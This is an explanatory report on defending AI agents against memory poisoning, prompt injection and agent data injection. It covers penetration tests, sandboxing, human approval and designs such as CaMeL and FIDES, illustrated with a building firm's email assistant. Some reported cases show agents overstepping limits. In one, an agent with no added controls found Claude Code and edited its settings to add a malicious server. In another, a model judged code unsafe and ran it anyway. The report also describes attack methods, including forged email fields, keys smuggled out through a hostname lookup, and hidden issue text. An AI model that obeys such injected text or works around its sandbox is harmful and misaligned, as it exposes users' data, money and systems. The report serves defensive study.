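*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that six kinds of memory attack on two agents succeeded about 50% of the time on average. The attacks worked better on agents that saved and retrieved memories more freely, and existing defences against prompt injection caught only some of them. The paper attributes the danger to software that retrieves saved entries without checking where they came from, at which point a stranger's claim looks the same as something the user said.

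Deleting a false memory is easy once someone has found it, but any summaries or further memories the assistant based on it will remain.

### False facts during a task

An attacker can also mislead an agent without leaving anything in a data store, most simply by lying. A job candidate can invent work experience in a CV, or a fraudster can email the building firm to say that a supplier has changed banks. People fall for these lies too, but an agent may act on one before anybody can question it.

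A more technical version makes the lie appear to come from a trusted source. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this *agent data injection* and classifies it as a form of indirect prompt injection. The model mistakes a stranger's text for reliable data, such as the name of an email's sender, and continues with the task its user gave it.

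The attack works because software usually passes emails to a model as structured records:

1. Each record has labelled fields for the sender, subject and body, with punctuation marking where each field begins and ends. The email service fills in the sender, while the person who wrote the email controls the body.
2. The attacker writes a body that contains what looks like the end of this record and the start of another, with a trusted person's name in the sender field.
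3. The software correctly handles the whole thing as one email. The model may read it as two.
4. If the manager has asked for bank details to be updated only when a supplier writes from its usual address, the forged record appears to meet her condition.

In SQL injection, an apostrophe typed by a customer matters only if the database reads it as the end of a name. A language model applies punctuation rules less strictly. In tests on GPT-5.2 using forged records, the attack worked 41.8% of the time when the software had marked the attacker's quotation marks as ordinary text, and 38.8% of the time when the attacker used dollar signs instead. Removing every character that might work this way made successful attacks rare in most tests, but also damaged ordinary content such as web addresses and file paths.

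Choi and colleagues tried the attack on real products. A fake button described in a product review led three web-browsing agents, including Claude in Chrome, to click "Buy Now" while summarising reviews. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gave each button a random identifier that the attacker couldn't predict. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran a stranger's command after a forged comment made it look like a project maintainer's advice. They also merged malicious code because its description contained a forged tool result showing harmless code, and they reviewed that instead of the actual code. The coding agents asked the user for permission first, but their explanations repeated the false information, so a user would have had little reason to refuse. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

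The researchers then compared their 108 data injections with 935 existing instruction injections in AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, using an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. Without additional defences, the instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the data injections 49.1%. A detector called Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the data injections. Another tool, which checks whether an agent's actions match its user's request, allowed 94 of them and sent the other 14 to a person for review, but gave the right reason for only one of those.

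The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack, because the 935 instruction injections were a fixed, public set that developers have had time to train against, while the data injections were new. It also used a model from December 2025. Still, tools designed to find instructions unsurprisingly missed text that contained none.

Random labels worked better in these tests. The software adds an unpredictable code to the name of each field, so a forged record has the wrong code. This reduced the attack success rate to 28.7%, while the agent completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a fake item to a list, such as an extra transaction, which the agent then included in a total. Only strict tracking of where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its tasks.

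### Where the established controls work

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (May 2025) announced the joint guidance. Most of the measures in the guidance are familiar from ordinary data security. They work best on a file that somebody checked and approved before an attacker changed it.

Suppose the building firm keeps an approved list of suppliers' bank accounts. When the manager approves the list, software calculates a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that changes if anything in the file does. She adds a *digital signature*, which lets others check that the approval came from her. If someone later changes an account number, the hash no longer matches, and the firm can restore the approved version from a backup. The assistant only needs to read the list, so the firm can also give it read-only access.

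Hashes defeat split-view poisoning if the people who compile a dataset record one for each item when they add it. If an expired domain later serves something different, the hash won't match and a developer can discard the download. Hashes can also show whether a model file has changed since the company tested it. In guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new one before use. It also warns that some model files can carry ordinary malware, which runs when a user loads the file. Companies can largely avoid this by using formats that can't contain executable code.

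None of this helps if the data was malicious when the company first approved it, because the hash of a poisoned document will still match. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that hashes and signatures can confirm that a file matches its source but can't detect changes made before publication. Harkins made a similar objection to encryption.

Text collected from the web is even harder to check, because there is no approved original to compare it with and pages often change for legitimate reasons. The NSA guidance suggests trusting some kinds of data only when they appear on many websites. That would make an attack harder, but it would also exclude accurate information that appears in only one place. The guidance describes filtering at this scale as a "best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

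Provenance records, which log where data came from and who changed it, are useful mainly once somebody suspects a source. If the firm learns that a supplier's attachment was malicious, it can look up all the memories the assistant saved after reading it and delete them together. But the records can't show that a statement is true, so to check the bank details, the manager would do better to phone the supplier on a number she already has.

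Backups have a similar limit, because someone has to know which version is clean. If a database starts producing errors on Tuesday, its operators can usually restore Monday's copy. But a false memory may have sat unused for weeks, in which case recent backups will contain it too. Restoring an older backup would also remove everything useful the assistant had saved since.

A developer may have no clean version of a poisoned model to restore. In the 250-document study, poisoned text was spread throughout training, so even a copy saved partway through could have learned from some of it. The developer would have to find the poisoned documents and train again without them, or continue training on clean data without knowing for certain whether that had worked. Cicotte's advice to restore the latest clean backup suits the airline's database much better than the model behind its chatbot.

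Monitoring may not give much warning either. The NSA guidance suggests that a sudden change in a model's performance is more likely than a gradual one to indicate an attack. But a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses its trigger.

It is also unclear how often attackers do this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it doesn't name a case.

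A company that buys its model from a supplier can't inspect the pretraining data, so it has to rely on the supplier's checks. The joint guidance recommends asking for a formal certificate that the training data contained no *known* compromised material. This gives suppliers a reason to check their data, and buyers can compare how thorough those checks are. But a supplier that has missed 250 poisoned documents among billions could sign the certificate in good faith.

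## Established controls applied to agents

Filters and training lower the odds that an attacker misleads a model, but some attacks get through. The damage then depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do. Companies have long contained faulty programs and dishonest employees with access control, sandboxes, network limits, careful handling of passwords, logs and human approval. These controls can also contain a misled model. Most of the controls need changes before they work well on agents, and testers have repeatedly found agents running without them.

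### Two penetration tests by IBM Research

In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission and report what they find. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on unnamed commercial agents.

The first agent fixed bugs in projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Anyone who can see a project can report a problem by opening an "issue". If the project's owner tagged the issue, the agent read it, searched a copy of the code and suggested a fix.

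The testers assumed an attacker would be either a contributor or an owner. A contributor can read a project's code and open issues but can't change anything, so they would hide instructions in an issue and wait for the owner to tag it. An owner controls one project and would try to reach other people's projects or the computers that run the agent.

Even the contributor could do serious damage. When a made-up error report contradicted the code, the agent often relied on the report, which could distort the fix it recommended. A contributor could also make the agent run any program on the cloud platform that hosted it. From there, the testers connected to an outside server and reached storage containing copies of other projects. The testers had the product's source code, which saved time, but they think a determined outsider could have learned the same things by trial and error. The agent explained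 its failures in public comments, so an attacker could have practised on a project of their own.

Three existing protections failed:

- **Approval by users.** The developers regarded the owner's tag as "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub's formatting let an attacker include text that the agent read and the web page didn't display, so owners approved issues they couldn't fully see.
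- **A list of permitted commands.** The developers based the list on commands the agent often used in benchmark tests, and left out obviously dangerous ones. Some of the permitted commands had little-known features that could start other programs. The software also stopped checking for banned commands once it had found a permitted one, so an attacker could attach one to the other.
- **Cloud monitoring.** The platform already hosted ordinary applications, and its monitoring didn't flag the attack because the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service.

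The second product let customers build chatbots from ready-made tools, one of which ran Python code. The testers assumed the attacker was a customer trying to get into the platform from their own chatbot. The model identified that the testers' code might be unsafe but ran it anyway. Customers could also bypass the model through another feature that ran any code they supplied. The environment had no limits on outgoing traffic and contained internal certificates. It also kept data between sessions, so one customer might have seen another's files.

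The second attack needed no prompt injection. Any service that runs customers' code has to isolate it, and cloud companies did this long before language models. The tests therefore support the advice to start with established controls, but they also show that it is dangerous to assume existing infrastructure already provides them. Because the tests covered only two products, they can't show how common the failures are.

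### Similar findings elsewhere

In July 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, reported four recurring failures after six months of testing agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* mostly covers agents that people use through a chat window. A 2026 guide from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gave advice on many of the same problems. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises the guide.

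| Failure NVIDIA found | NVIDIA's advice | SANS and AWS advice | IBM's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many people can use the agent | Restrict it to authorised users and match their permissions | Filter records by the user's permissions before the model sees them | A contributor's text could steer the first agent |
| The agent can run any code | Avoid command-line tools or isolate them | Refuse every tool call that no rule allows | Both products |
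| No limits on outgoing traffic | Block all destinations except those the task needs | Cut off traffic when an agent misbehaves | Both products |
| The agent can read passwords and keys | Keep them in a separate manager | Issue temporary credentials with narrow permissions | Certificates exposed in the second product |

According to both sets of advice, written instructions to the model are not a security control. NVIDIA's testers often got agents to comply just by claiming that they were administrators or were debugging the system.

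Both also come from companies with something to sell. NVIDIA recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell. Gee Rittenhouse, who co-wrote the SANS guide, oversees the security products that AWS promotes in *Agentic security*. *Agentic security* describes the work as "extending what already works", and NVIDIA writes in a post about OpenShell and related software that securing agents "doesn't require reinventing security". Both statements are close to Dell's reply. The agreement with IBM's findings makes the list of failures more credible, but none of these sources measures how often attacks succeed after a company follows the advice.

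### Access control and least privilege

Access control for an agent has to cover both who may use it and what it may do for them. The failure NVIDIA saw most often was an agent that held one employee's credentials and answered anyone on the company's network. A colleague could then use that employee's access by asking the agent, which is another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

Limiting what an agent may do is harder. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents typically have access to all their tools at all times, whether or not the task requires them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting which tools an agent can see, when it may use them, what details it may put in a request, how much data comes back, and what authority it may pass to another agent. Setting such limits on a cloud platform can take extra work. AWS says the permissions assigned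 to an agent on its service apply to everything the agent does, so developers who want narrower limits have to obtain temporary credentials for individual tools.

The details of an agent's request can matter more than which tool it uses. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's monthly rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Hidden text in the notice also tells the agent to redirect another regular payment to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that only allows or forbids the tool cannot permit the first and block the second.

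Attack success rates can hide this weakness. If the model ignores the hidden text, the test records a failed attack, even if the permission check would have allowed the payment. Sharma and colleagues therefore present each defence with actions the task doesn't need and record which ones it allows:

leakage = total weight of unneeded actions allowed ÷ total weight of unneeded actions tested

An easily reversed action that affects only the user, such as reading the wrong file, has a weight of 1. An irreversible action involving money or another person has a weight of 27. Suppose a defence must block 27 unnecessary file reads and one payment to a stranger. If it blocks all the reads but allows the payment, its leakage is 27 ÷ 54, or 50%, even though it blocked 27 of the 28 actions.

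The researchers tested five defences on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and found large differences in leakage. Two defences had almost the same leakage, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more of its tasks with one than with the other. Tighter permissions therefore don't always make an agent less useful.

Detailed rules have problems too. OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, has separate lists of permissions for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool. Eykholt and colleagues, who examined it in February 2026, warn that users may misunderstand which list takes priority and allow more than they intended. Even a perfect rule about recipients wouldn't help if someone had changed the amount in the landlord's notice, because the agent would pay the landlord the wrong sum.

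### Sandboxes and outgoing traffic

A sandbox limits what a program can do, whatever instructions it receives. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) recommends enforcing these limits through the operating system. The agent's own software can check the command a model requests, but it can't detect which other programs that command starts. The operating system can restrict all of them, which would have reduced the damage when IBM's testers got around the list of permitted commands.

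Agents need a few extra precautions. Many products sandbox only command-line tools, while extensions and start-up scripts run outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit its own settings may be able to give itself more permissions, so NVIDIA recommends blocking such edits even if the user approves them. It also recommends a full virtual machine, because many lighter sandboxes share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw there could let a program escape. Regularly deleting and rebuilding the sandbox prevents old files and passwords from building up.

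*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) tested ready-made controls on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, both set to allow every action. Adding a sandbox raised Claude Code's score on the sandboxing tests from 58.3% to 100% and Codex's from 50% to 83.3%. Adding a filter for malicious content didn't change either agent's score on the tests for that filter. Gore used only 23 simple tests, designed to check whether each control worked at all, so the results don't predict how well a sandbox would withstand a skilled attacker.

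One accident in Gore's study shows why the limits matter. Gore asked a third agent, which had no added controls, to connect to a malicious tool server. The agent's software didn't support such connections, so the agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and added the server to that program's settings. A sandbox that restricted the agent to its own folder could have prevented this.

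Network limits make it harder for an attacker to receive stolen data or control the agent's computer directly. When a company had set these limits up well, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable.

The usual weakness is an approved service that forwards requests elsewhere, as a Microsoft Teams service did in EchoLeak. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the same weakness in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. The agents couldn't connect directly to the internet, but they used a shared service for downloading software to send requests to outside sites and exchange messages with agents in other sandboxes.

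### Passwords and keys

Developers often supply passwords and access keys as environment variables, which the operating system gives to a program when it starts. This keeps them off the disk and is reasonable when only the company's own code runs in that environment. But an agent with a command-line tool can print the variables. NVIDIA's testers also found keys in command histories, settings files and code repositories.

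Network limits didn't fully solve the problem. In some tests where the limits blocked a direct connection, NVIDIA's testers gradually persuaded agents to display their keys in the chat window. NVIDIA recommends keeping long-lived keys away from agents. If a task needs a key, the company running the agent can issue one with few permissions and cancel it when the task ends.

At the building firm, the software that sends email can hold the account password, while the model only outputs a request to send a message. An attacker who misleads the model then can't steal the password and log in later. They could still get a message sent from the manager's account, because the assistant needs permission to send email from it to do its job.

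### Logs

Logs can help people find out what a misled model did and prevent a repeat, but they can't stop it from acting. An ordinary log might show that the assistant sent a file but not which email led to the request. Eykholt and colleagues found that the systems they tested didn't always log the agent's intermediate steps. SANS and AWS recommend saving every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter. That would give the building firm a second copy of its confidential mail to protect.

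Using logs to detect an attack in progress is harder. The SANS and AWS guide advises collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before adjusting alerts, because tools designed to monitor people are often inaccurate for agents. Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents keep running during that month. The guide also recommends automatically suspending an agent if it exceeds a set limit, such as an unusual number of file downloads. That could interrupt a large theft, but one email with the payroll file attached might not exceed any limit.

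### Human approval

Requiring approval lets a person stop a harmful action before it happens. It only helps if that person pays attention and has enough information to judge the request.

People find it hard to stay attentive when they review an agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent. The experimenters replaced one of the agent's permission prompts with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but the experiment suggests that many people approve out of habit.

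Anthropic used the experiment to support replacing most prompts with auto mode, its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with code to lose. Auto mode also relies on a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

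A permission prompt may not give even an attentive user enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't explain its effect on the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the requested action itself may not contain the information someone needs. The manager could read a draft reply containing a bank account number and have no way of knowing that the number came from a document a fraudster had uploaded.

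People also struggle to notice when an agent is misleading them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks, including one with an email assistant, and secretly compromised the agents. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and made the facts easy to check.

These findings support asking for approval less often and at more useful moments. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they give plans more thought. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that agents confirm the goal before starting, ask permission only for risky actions, and make mistakes easy to undo. NVIDIA's January guidance says that approving a dangerous action once should never authorise it again later. That rule would produce frequent prompts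 unless the sandbox already allowed most routine work, so approval depends on the other controls to keep requests rare.

### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin by the security principles they violated. Most of the attacks violated more than one principle.

| Principle | What went wrong | Attacks |
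|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data moved between trusted and untrusted places without adequate control | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent had more access than its task needed | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Something got past the security checks | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | An attacker could alter a part of the system that security depended on | 2 |
| Human weak link | The design didn't allow for human error | 2 |

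These counts come from the paper's summary table. The paper's descriptions of three attacks list slightly different principles, and using those lists instead would raise the count for least privilege to seven.

In one of the attacks, an instruction hidden in a code file caused Claude Code to read a file containing access keys. Claude Code normally asked for approval before running commands that could send data to unknown sites, but its developers had exempted a common command for testing network connections. That command first looks up the name of the computer it will contact. The attacker had the agent put the keys into that name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker's server.

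The researchers count this as a failure of least privilege, because the agent could run the command with any arguments, and of information flow, because secret data reached an unknown server. The company could have interrupted the attack with either of two controls described earlier: keeping the keys out of the agent's reach, or allowing name lookups only through a trusted server, as NVIDIA recommends.

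The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Its authors selected the cases to support their argument that security belongs outside the model, and at least eight of the eleven come from EmbraceTheRed, a security blog that one of them is affiliated with. A principle that every attack violates is also too broad to help developers much in deciding what to fix first. Most importantly, the claim that a principle would have prevented an attack is untested. Nobody rebuilt the products with the missing controls, repeated the attacks and checked whether the agents could still do their work. The researchers admit that some of their proposed defences would be incomplete or restrict useful features.

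### What remains for the email assistant

The building firm could apply all of these controls without changing the model. Only the manager can give the assistant tasks. The assistant can read but not edit invoices and the approved supplier list, and it can't read the payroll folder. It can email only addresses on the list and attach only the recipient's invoices. The mail software holds the password, the network blocks other outgoing traffic, and a separate system stores the logs. The manager approves any message that mentions bank details.

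With these controls working, a stranger's email can't make the assistant send out the payroll file or replace a supplier's account number. Other harms remain:

- **False messages to suppliers.** The assistant still has permission to write to them.
- **Leaks between suppliers.** It could tell one supplier what another charges, unless the firm limits each task to one supplier's messages and invoices.
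- **Hijacked supplier accounts.** A criminal who takes over a real supplier's email account has an approved address and can receive whatever the assistant may send there.
- **False information for the manager.** The assistant could repeat a fraudster's account number in a summary. If she then pays it through her bank, none of the controls on the assistant apply.
- **Omissions.** An injected instruction could make it leave an urgent complaint out of that summary. There would be no suspicious action for a permission check to refuse.
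- **Nuisance.** It could send dozens of pointless replies, though a daily limit would reduce the damage.

SANS and AWS advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders in one agent. The assistant has all three because it needs them to answer a supplier's question about an invoice.

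## Designs that keep untrusted text away from powerful actions

Since 2023, researchers have proposed designs in which a stranger's text can mislead a model but cannot trigger a harmful action. Some are rules of thumb that the building firm could apply in an afternoon, while others need new software between the model and its tools.

### Three rules of thumb

Willison (2025) had already named the combination that SANS and AWS advise against in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker who controls some of the untrusted content can use it to make the agent retrieve the private data and send it out. Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination entirely.

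People can apply this rule without understanding the model, but they need to recognise the three ingredients. A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public issues (which anyone can file), read private code and publish changes. The ability to send data out is often the hardest ingredient to spot, because loading an image or showing the user a link can also do it, as in EchoLeak.

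The email assistant breaks the rule unless the manager sends its messages herself. The rule covers only data theft, so it misses other attacks. Suppose the firm builds another agent that reads incoming mail and updates suppliers' details in the shared files, but can't send anything out. This agent lacks one of Willison's three ingredients, but a stranger's email could still make it change a supplier's bank account number.

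Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case by broadening the last ingredient. Its three properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent may have at most two in one session, which lasts until the agent starts again with an empty prompt. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to check them.

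Meta tries the rule on an email assistant and finds three ways to comply. The building firm could use any of them:

- The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. This fails if a criminal takes over a supplier's account.
- The assistant has no access to sensitive data. It then can't look up an invoice.
- The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or the manager checks each draft.

The assistant complies in the last way, by using an approved supplier list. But an injected instruction could still make it tell the roofer what the plumber charges, because both are trusted recipients, even though the roofer isn't entitled to that information.

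Memory causes another problem, because Meta's rule applies to a single session. If an attachment plants a false memory, a later session that opens no outside mail would seem to have only two of the properties, even though a stranger wrote part of what the model reads. The firm would have to treat the memory itself as untrusted input. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover false information in an answer, that people may confirm warnings blindly, and that a background task may have nobody available to approve it.

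David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. Under this rule, when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If the assistant opens an email from the roofer, it may do only what the roofer may do, such as check the status of the roofer's invoices. It can answer the roofer's question, but it can't look up the plumber's prices.

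This works well for one message at a time but badly when the manager asks for a summary of everything that arrived overnight. Once the assistant has read one stranger's email, it has only that stranger's privileges, so it can't open the next email in the manager's inbox. The software could give each message to a fresh copy of the model, but something would still have to combine the results, and strangers' text may have influenced all of them.

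### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to build agents that keep untrusted text away from powerful actions. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, Google, IBM and elsewhere, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They ask instead what useful agents developers could build if the agents didn't have to handle every task. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

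| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though a hostile user may pick an unsuitable action |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the details of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
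| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | Change what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen from the prompt |

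The map-reduce pattern suits a request to collect this month's invoices and email them to the accountant. A separate model labels each file only as an invoice or not, and the software gathers the files labeled as invoices. A malicious file can end up among them, but an attacker could also achieve that with a fake invoice. The file can't affect how the system treats any other file.

Fixing a plan in advance gives only partial protection. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. Text in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can alter the email's entire contents. More flexible tools increase the danger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. An injected instruction could still make it search for sensitive files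 and move them to a public network drive.

They also consider an email assistant like the building firm's. When it drafts a reply to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could make it look up extra confidential information and encode it in the draft as invisible characters. The manager could then approve the draft without noticing the hidden information. Internal messages can also do damage, for example by asking a colleague to ignore a security alert.

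The researchers expect fixed plans to limit an email assistant only slightly, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. That is reasonable for "tell my regular collaborators I'm away next week", but less convincing for "answer any suppliers who wrote overnight", where the right action might depend on whether a supplier wants an invoice, a delivery date or a signature.

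### CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a design with two models. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads outside text. The privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output. It refers to that output by a placeholder, such as "email summary 1", and ordinary software fills in the text when a tool needs it.

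In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers described a flaw in this arrangement and a system called CaMeL that fixes it (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). Suppose a user asks the system to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes gets the quarantined model to return a different address. The privileged model never reads the attacker's text and follows its own plan exactly, but the document still goes to the attacker.

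CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an *interpreter*, a program that runs the plan line by line and records where each value came from. Say the building firm's manager asks the assistant to send the site plan to the address in the roofer's latest email. The planning model would write something like this:

```
email   = latest_email(sender="Harlow Roofing")
address = ask_reader("Where should the plan go?", email, type=EmailAddress)
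plan    = open_file("site-plan.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=plan)
```

The system then works as follows:

1. The planning model sees the manager's request and a description of the tools. It writes the program before anyone opens the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as outside text.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter rejects anything that isn't in the form of an email address, so a paragraph of instructions can't get through, but an attacker's address can.
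4. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter labels it as untrusted too.
5. The interpreter opens the site plan and notes who may read it.
6. Before sending, the interpreter checks the firm's policy. If the address is on the approved list and its owner may read the plan, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the manager or refuses.

The last check doesn't require anybody to recognise an attack. Neither a thief's address nor the roofer's genuine new address is on the list, so either one triggers a question to the manager. The software can at least show her that the address came from an email rather than from her own records, which most permission prompts can't do.

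CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they are tags on data that record details such as where the data came from and who may read it.

The design can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the manager's own computer. The company that supplies the planning model would then see her request but none of her mail.

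Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't simply add more AI. The CaMeL paper says that the design effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark, but that prompt injection is not yet solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the security policies, and users may tire of requests to approve actions.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured how much text models processed, with and without CaMeL, when agents operated a computer through its screen. Over 17 tasks, the models read 1.8 million tokens and wrote 13,000 without a defence. With CaMeL, they read 2.95 million and wrote 456,000, at a cost of $5.40. Part of the increase probably comes from how the experiment was run, because the defended agents had five attempts at each task. The undefended agent's cost is listed as zero only because its model ran on the researchers' own machines.

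Developers also have to document their tools more carefully. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by reading it, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code for output it will never see. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of cooperating agents, found that this version needed full descriptions of every tool's output to complete a reasonable share of tasks. The paper calls writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job. That would be true for the firm's three tools, but a company that connects hundreds of tools from different suppliers would have more work to do.

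### Labels on mixed data

CaMeL's tags are a form of *information flow control*, in which software labels data by source and sensitivity and enforces rules about where it may go. A sandbox or permission check controls whether an agent can open a file, while information flow control also restricts what happens to the contents afterwards.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules for combining labels. They work at Microsoft, and their system is called FIDES. A label can list the people who may read a piece of data and the people who may have written it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets this label:

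readers of the result = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second

writers of the result = writers of the first ∪ writers of the second

The symbol ∩ means "in both lists" and ∪ means "in either list". Suppose the manager and the roofer may read the roofer's invoice, and the manager and the plumber may read the plumber's price list:

{manager, roofer} ∩ {manager, plumber} = {manager}

Only the manager may read a document based on both the invoice and the price list. If the roofer wrote the invoice and the plumber wrote the price list, either of them may have influenced the document.

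Two policies use these labels. An *integrity* policy allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it. A *confidentiality* policy allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. Meta's rule permits the assistant to tell the roofer what the plumber charges, but the confidentiality policy would have stopped it. On its own, the confidentiality policy would prevent an injected instruction from sending data to someone who shouldn't have it, but not from taking effect in other ways.

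Language models make the labels hard to use. Suppose the assistant has both documents in its prompt and writes to the roofer, "We'll pay your invoice on Friday." The sentence probably contains nothing from the plumber's price list, but nobody can show that the list didn't influence it. The sentence therefore has to carry the labels of everything in the prompt, so the policy blocks a harmless message.

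The effect also builds up. Each document the assistant reads can only shorten the list of permitted readers and lengthen the list of possible writers, so a long task may eventually leave the assistant unable to do anything useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating information from different sources inside a model as an open research challenge. Costa and colleagues describe, but don't use, a partial remedy, which is to work out which messages influenced an answer and generate it again from those alone, so that the new answer can have a less restrictive label.

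### How FIDES keeps labels from spreading

FIDES mostly avoids the problem by hiding data from the planning model. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the conversation's current label. It adds the data to the prompt if doing so wouldn't make the conversation's label stricter. It stores the rest in variables and gives the model only their names. For example, if an email's sender address is reliable but its body isn't, FIDES can show the model the address and hide the body.

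Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text. Costa and colleagues use the example of a user who wants the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting:

1. The software fetches the emails and hides their contents in a variable.
2. A quarantined model answers whether they include a meeting request. The software allows it to answer only yes or no.
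3. The planning model looks at the answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model requests a calendar event with those details, still without having seen them.

Strictly speaking, this breaks the integrity policy, because untrusted emails influenced the decision to create an event. FIDES can make an exception based on how much information an answer can hold. A yes-or-no answer holds one bit, which isn't enough to carry an instruction like "forward the payroll file". A choice among eight options holds three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), while free text has no such limit.

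The amount of information is a poor measure of harm, though. If the question is whether a supplier has changed its bank account, one false "yes" may be enough for a fraud to succeed. Together, twenty yes-or-no answers about one email let its author choose among 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. An attacker could still only steer the agent among actions its program already allows, so the danger depends on those actions.

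### What the protection costs in usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks using GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed when not under attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate tests. The averages weight the four environments equally.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
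| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

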